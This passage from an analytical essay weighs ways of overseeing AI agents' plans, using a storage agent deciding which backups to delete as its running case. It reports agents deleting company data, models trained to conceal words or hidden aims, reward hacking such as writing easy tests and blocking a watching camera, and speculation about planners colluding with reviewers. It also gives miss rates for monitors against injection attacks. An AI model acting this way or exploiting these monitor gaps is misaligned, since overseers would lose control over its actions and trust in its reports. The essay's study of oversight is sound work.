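*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against the common suspicion that such tools just reword the text around the token. It used three versions of a model that had each learned to conceal a different word. All three were given the same text, but the descriptions revealed three different words. Reading activations clearly helps in cases like this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it can beat reading the transcript only where the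 activations hold something that the transcript doesn't. Much of what the storage agent intends probably follows from its instructions and the files it has read, so the gain there could be small.

Other critics question what a correct-looking description proves. For example, descriptions mention testing less often when researchers make a test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the activations might reflect something else, such as how artificial the prompt looks, rather than a belief about being tested. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that even accurately rebuilt activations do not show that the model is sensitive to what the description mentions. Both objections seem right, and they are why Anthropic's researchers followed up their findings with other tests.

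*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that tools that read activations did not improve predictions of how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits its prompt, compared with reading the transcript alone. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the plain-language descriptions of activations explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the claims tested. On this evidence, operators would learn more by telling the storage agent about a customer's lawsuit and seeing whether its plan changes than by reading its activations, and the test is simpler to run.

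### Reasoning that was never written

The same tools can be used to study latent reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to answer mathematics problems without writing any working, so any intermediate steps had to take place in its activations. They then checked whether the description taken just before the answer named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Performance on this check improved early in the autoencoder's training and later declined, even though the autoencoder kept getting better at rebuilding activations. A description can also name a plausible technique when the model used a different one.

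Models that feed their activations back into themselves without writing text would be harder to read. If a model did this a thousand times between two tokens, an investigator would have a thousand sets of activations to describe and no text to check the descriptions against.

### Approving a plan found in activations

To approve the storage plan, the engineer needs to see a deletion that may be dozens of actions away, along with the files it would affect. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the rhyming word came, on average, only eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. An agent may also have no distant plan when it starts. The agents at PocketOS and SaaStr seem to have chosen to delete only after running into a problem, so their activations at the start would probably have looked harmless.

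False alarms would be a problem even with a much better reader. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, the check for suspicion of testing flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%. Suppose a detector of harmful plans had the same false-alarm rate and caught 90% of real cases. If 20 of every 1,000 plans were harmful, it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 39 false ones, and an engineer could reasonably investigate them all. If only one plan in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise about 400 false alarms for each harmful plan, and people would soon stop reading the alarms.

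Probes have particular trouble with unfamiliar tasks. A probe for destructive plans needs examples of them, and the most worrying plans are those nobody has seen. Plain-language descriptions of activations need no such examples, and they showed promise in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who gave an automated investigator a model that had learned to pursue a hidden aim. Using the descriptions, the investigator could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior without access to the data that had taught it the aim. But the result depended on the layer, and descriptions from a later layer missed the cause.

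The length of the descriptions limits how much anyone can read. Each description is about 500 tokens long and covers one token of the agent's work, so describing every token of a 10,000-token session would take five million tokens. Averaging activations over several tokens reduces this total, but it can hide a signal that appears at only one of them. For a rented commercial model, the developer would usually have to read the activations.

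Approving plans also requires a way to reject them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to overrule a rhyme plan in Opus 4.6 by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steering the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and some of the results were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Because steering is this unreliable, an engineer who found a planned deletion in an agent's activations would do better to block the delete command than to try to change the plan.

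## What happens when plans are too many or too hard for people to review?

The storage agent's plan has four steps, and an engineer can read it in a minute. Another plan might rely on knowledge that no reader has, so even an attentive expert couldn't tell what it would result in. Thousands of agents might also produce simple plans faster than people can read them. Researchers and companies have proposed ways to address both problems, though in some of these, no person reads the plan.

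### Plans that use facts people don't know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in the institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could not check the plans that matter most. He is writing about AI far more capable than people and about what he calls a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example, which he doesn't recommend, is to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on.

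People can't perform a pivotal act today, so a plan for one must use facts about the world that they don't know. Without those facts, they can't work out everything the plan would do. If people could trace an AI's plans completely, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field, and so too weak for the job. Yudkowsky concludes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who has a correct design for an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody had yet discovered.

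This argument sets a higher standard than approval requires. The engineer only has to rule out unacceptable effects of the storage plan, not foresee every effect. The thirteenth-century reader could also test the air conditioner design by building a small one. People have adopted many useful things through trials like this, including aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a trial doesn't help with an act that happens once and can't be undone, and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with such acts.

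In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that would succeed in inventing a fast software copy of the human brain. He thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even if the agent hated no one. The task is so hard that success usually requires abilities that could also do a lot of other damage. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both.

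If Bensinger is right, even a very good reviewer would fail. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 such plans are lethal, and the reviewer rejects 95% of the lethal plans and none of the safe ones. The reviewer then approves about 50 lethal plans and one safe plan, so 98% of the approved plans are lethal. In the storage case, where one plan in fifty was harmful, a reviewer caught only 60% of the harmful plans, yet fewer than 1% of the approved plans were harmful.

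The result depends on treating an AI's plan as a random draw. Bensinger argues that current training methods search for whatever works, so the AIs they produce will make plans that resemble random ones more than those of very clever people, even if the AIs learn from human writing. The plans that agents write today look much more human than that. Nobody has tested the claim on goals as ambitious as the ones Bensinger discusses, and it is hard to imagine a safe test.

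### Is checking easier than inventing?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful AI systems with the wrong aims were already running. But he calls the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

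Christiano also disputes the assumptions behind the claim. He thinks AI could reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as safety research, without any single pivotal act. He expects early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, at first with many people involved. Such projects produce intermediate results that people can check. He adds that AI systems might know much the same things as people but think faster, in which case their plans would rely less on facts people haven't discovered.

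Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that some tasks are much quicker to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write but little time to try out. However, a visitor trying out the website can see that the photographs load, but not that the site is leaking passwords. Checking is quick for the properties the checker thought to test, and in many fields the hard part is knowing what to test.

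Experts can miss flaws too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Kempe's mistake was unintentional, but an agent that wanted its plan approved could choose the flaws that reviewers are least likely to find.

A proof that a computer can check removes most of these difficulties. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A program checked every step, so readers can rely on the proof without trusting the agents or following their idea. They still have to read the theorem, which states that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The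 checker confirms only what the theorem states, so a reader interested in a fluid with no outside force would have to notice that the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Most plans can't be checked against anything as exact as a theorem. The engineer could define "free two terabytes" precisely, but not "do nothing that the company will regret". The Safeguarded AI programme aimed to write such definitions for limited settings. Outside those settings, Christiano's reply is most convincing when people can test a result before relying on it, and least convincing when the harm would be subtle, irreversible and possibly intended.

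### Separating the planner from the actor

Eric Drexler proposes that no single system should both form a plan and act on it. In what he calls an open agency, several models receive the objective as a prompt and write different plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people choose. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and schedule, while further systems monitor the results.

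In the storage case, three models might each propose a way to cut the bill. A fourth could work out the savings, and a fifth could look for ways each plan might lose data. The engineer would pick one plan, and an agent with permission for only those steps would carry it out. Since another system has to follow the plan, the planner has to write it down. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, which would count against any plan that only its author understood and against a brilliant plan of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

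Drexler supports the proposal with argument and analogy rather than an experiment. People already use AI this way when they ask for travel suggestions and then choose what to book. He thinks the approach suits long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory, and that a single agent may be better for tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to Drexler's earlier idea that developers could split AI into separate services. He argued that either the parts would be too limited to do anything important, or one of them would be so capable that controlling it would pose the whole problem of controlling AI. In an open agency, that part would be the planner, which could write plans that satisfied the critics while serving some aim of its own.

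Drexler replies that an open agency divides roles without limiting ability, so the critics can be as capable as the planner. He also argues that collusion between such systems would be fragile under conditions that are natural to set up. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to collude successfully. For example, a planner might commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approved its design. Experiments on current models cannot settle what far more capable ones would do. With current agents, shared ignorance seems a more pressing worry than collusion. All five models in the storage case would believe the live database was complete, because they would all be working from the same records.

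### Critics and debates

A critic model makes review easier by showing a person where to look. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that has written an entire code base. People are poor at finding subtle bugs in so much code, but if another model points out a possible bug, a person only has to decide whether it is real.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether AI critics could help people review code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false reports.

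Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei extended this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person judges which was more convincing. Each model has a reason to attack the other's weakest claim, so the dispute should narrow to something the judge can check. Suppose the storage agent says the old backups contain nothing unique. Its opponent names one customer whose invoice is in the March backup but not in the live database. The engineer can look up that customer in a minute, whereas comparing all the backups with the database would take days.

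In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. For each question, two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. The conditions were favourable, since the answer was in the story and software confirmed the quotations were genuine. Cases for and against an answer helped much less in Palod and colleagues' experiment, where the two sides did not respond to each other.

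Debate may also fail even if both models know the truth. A dishonest model can build a long argument that its opponent knows contains an error but can't say where. The judge then sees a detailed argument against an unsupported objection. Debate also can't reveal the lost customer records unless one of the debaters has looked for them.

### Asking what the planner knows

A planner may predict something about its plan that it doesn't mention. To choose between plans, for instance, the storage agent might predict that some customer searches will fail after the deletion. In a 2021 report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of extracting such predictions "eliciting latent knowledge". If engineers could ask "Will any customer lose a record?" and be sure of getting the planner's real prediction, they wouldn't need to understand the plan.

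A straightforward approach is to train a second model, a reporter, to answer questions from the planner's activations, using correct answers that people supply in cases they understand. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One would report the information encoded in the planner's activations, while the other would predict what a person would believe after looking at the same evidence. Their answers differ only when the person is mistaken, so people can't supply examples that favour the first reporter over the second.

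No known method is certain to produce the honest reporter, but there is some encouraging evidence from simpler cases. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' activations could usually still recover the right answer. However, the researchers had planted the mistakes and knew the right answers. An honest reporter could also report only what the planner knows, and the storage agent never learned about last spring's deletion.

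### Training on steps that an overseer can foresee

Developers could also train agents so that they don't learn plans too subtle for people to follow. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it, however much later they arrive:

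r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, A:

r₁ + A.

The overseer bases A on how useful they expect the step to be, without waiting to see what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn a long strategy only if each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

Suppose an agent shortens an archive's retention period on Tuesday, and the bill falls a week later, which earns the agent 10 points. Ordinary training credits those points to Tuesday's step and makes it more likely. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no good reason for the change gives it, say, −1, and the agent learns to avoid it even if the overseer doesn't detect the scheme to erase the backups.

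Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, its tests were better and so were its programs.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan. The reward favoured biased decisions, so ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the summary. MONA prevented this.
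- An agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. With MONA, it did the intended task.

In these settings, ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward by cheating, while MONA did better at what the researchers wanted. But MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. An agent trained with MONA would learn such a move only if the overseer recognised its value. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. Two of the experiments had only two steps and the third was a simple game, so they don't show how much ability an agent would lose on long, open-ended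 work.

### Approving only dangerous actions

The Navier–Stokes agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours. If each took one action a minute, they took 52.8 million actions in total. Approving each action in ten seconds would have required about 1,700 people working without a break for the whole 88 hours. This wasn't necessary because people could check the finished proof. But an agent that moves money or deletes data produces no such proof, and by the time people check its work, the harm may already have happened.

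An operator can reduce the work by having software hold only irreversible or high-stakes actions. If it held one action in 1,000, reviewers would receive 52,800 requests, and ten people working around the clock could spend a full minute on each. A large company could do this. Holding only these actions also fits the earlier calculation, in which a review was worthwhile mainly when the possible loss was large.

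It is hard to decide which actions to hold for review. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a single mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. A rule that holds every delete command would miss a deletion confirmed by a click on the storage provider's website. They also warn that a short delay can make a check out of date. If the engineer verifies at noon that a second copy exists and another program removes it at one, a deletion at two destroys the last copy. The software should check the important facts again just before it acts.

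Fewer requests should also help reviewers stay attentive, but this may not be enough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but even the early rate was very low. However, these testers had no data of their own at risk, and engineers who see only a few serious requests might do much better.

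Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they read plans with some care. However, rejection rates don't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

### Review by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, as with the automatic reviewer in Codex, a second model checks actions before they run. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans. The practical reason, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, is that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run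 in parallel.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6%. Anthropic's totals imply these overlaps:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the human reviewers and auto mode to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

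Other tests in Anthropic's article are harder to interpret. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test, none of 720 attacks through hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, wrote attacks meant to get past the reviewer, and the reviewer still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

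Even a small share of misses matters when there are many actions. If one in 100 of the 52,800 held actions were dangerous, a reviewer that caught 89% of them would let about 58 through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The commands in the experiment also looked dangerous even without context. "Delete every backup more than ninety days old" might attract a reviewing model's attention because it is irreversible, but the model wouldn't know about the missing customer records. If it approved the deletion because the user had asked for a smaller bill, it would make the same mistake as the engineer, but faster. And if future agents can collude, as Yudkowsky fears, an agent could naturally collude with the model that reviews its work.

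### Limits set beforehand

An operator can also decide in advance what an agent may do and then leave it alone. The simplest limits are permissions, budgets and deadlines. Baum and colleagues develop a fuller version that they call anticipatory oversight. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda", which contains

- the purposes of the work, and which of them matters most if they conflict,
- the actions, tools, data and contacts that the agent may use,
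- the values and commitments that should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person.

The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards the person reads the records, notices what the agenda left out and revises it. In their example, an agent handling a research leader's correspondence declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a clash with an earlier commitment. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader might have approved each refusal individually, since the problem appears only in the pattern. After seeing the pattern, the leader can add a rule that protects time for students.

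Writing an agenda doesn't make an agent follow it, so Baum and colleagues rely on training, restrictions built into the agent's software, and outside controls such as isolated environments and automatic alarms. They also require that the agenda preserve the reasons behind its rules, that people be able to compare the agent's records with it, and that revisions reach the agent quickly. A million justifications that no person can read would not meet these requirements. Baum and colleagues think nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until its developers can meet them.

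They distinguish four ways for the arrangement to fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the storage case | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits something important or puts it badly | The engineer never mentions last copies | The person who wrote the agenda |
| Translation | The system can't turn the agenda into something the agent can use | "Keep legal evidence" becomes a search for files with "legal" in the name | The provider of the system |
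| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda while working | The agent deletes a last copy despite the rule | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly reads the records against the agenda | The engineer files the weekly log unread | The person in charge, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

Harm sometimes occurs even though everyone did their part. Baum and colleagues hold that the person in charge must still explain and justify the agenda to those affected, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability" and distinguish it from blame, which depends on whether the person has a good answer.

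Baum and colleagues also raise the objection that all this may create an illusion of control. Agendas, logs and records of revisions look like oversight even if nobody uses them to change anything. A company could produce them to satisfy a regulator while its agents carry on as before. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements make such empty oversight easier to recognise, but admit that their account does not prevent it. That seems a fair answer for a philosophical account, but someone outside the company would have to recognise that the oversight was empty.

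Revising the agenda comes too late to prevent a loss that can't be undone, which is a more serious weakness here. Escalation conditions can stop an irreversible action in time, but only if the engineer thought to include them. Ten thousand agents would also produce far more records than one person could read. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge and leave agents that negotiate with one another for later work.

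### Which of these still inspect a plan?

The proposals differ a good deal in what they leave for a person to judge:

| Approach | What a person judges before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Open agency | Several written plans, with other models' criticisms |
| Critics and debate | The plan, with attention drawn to disputed points |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | The plan's outcome, as the planner predicts it |
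| Computer-checked proof | The statement that the proof has to establish |
| Approval of high-stakes actions | A small share of the actions |
| MONA | Nothing, unless the operator adds a review, because the overseer's judgments shape training |
| Review by a second model | Only the actions that the model passes on |
| Anticipatory oversight | The rules, and any decisions that the agent hands back |

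With open agency, critics and debate, people still inspect the plan, but they have help. Eliciting latent knowledge would also help them inspect it if the method worked, though the engineer would be approving a forecast without necessarily understanding the steps behind it. A proof checker inspects every step, leaving the person to inspect only the goal. Requiring approval for high-stakes actions lets people refuse those actions, but it can miss harm that builds up from many actions that nobody thought worth holding for approval.

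The other three approaches replace inspection with something else. MONA relies on the agent's training, using a second model relies on that model's judgment, and anticipatory oversight relies on rules and later correction. An engineer who has written a good agenda knows what the storage agent is allowed to do this week, but would have to ask for its plan to find out which backups it intends to delete.
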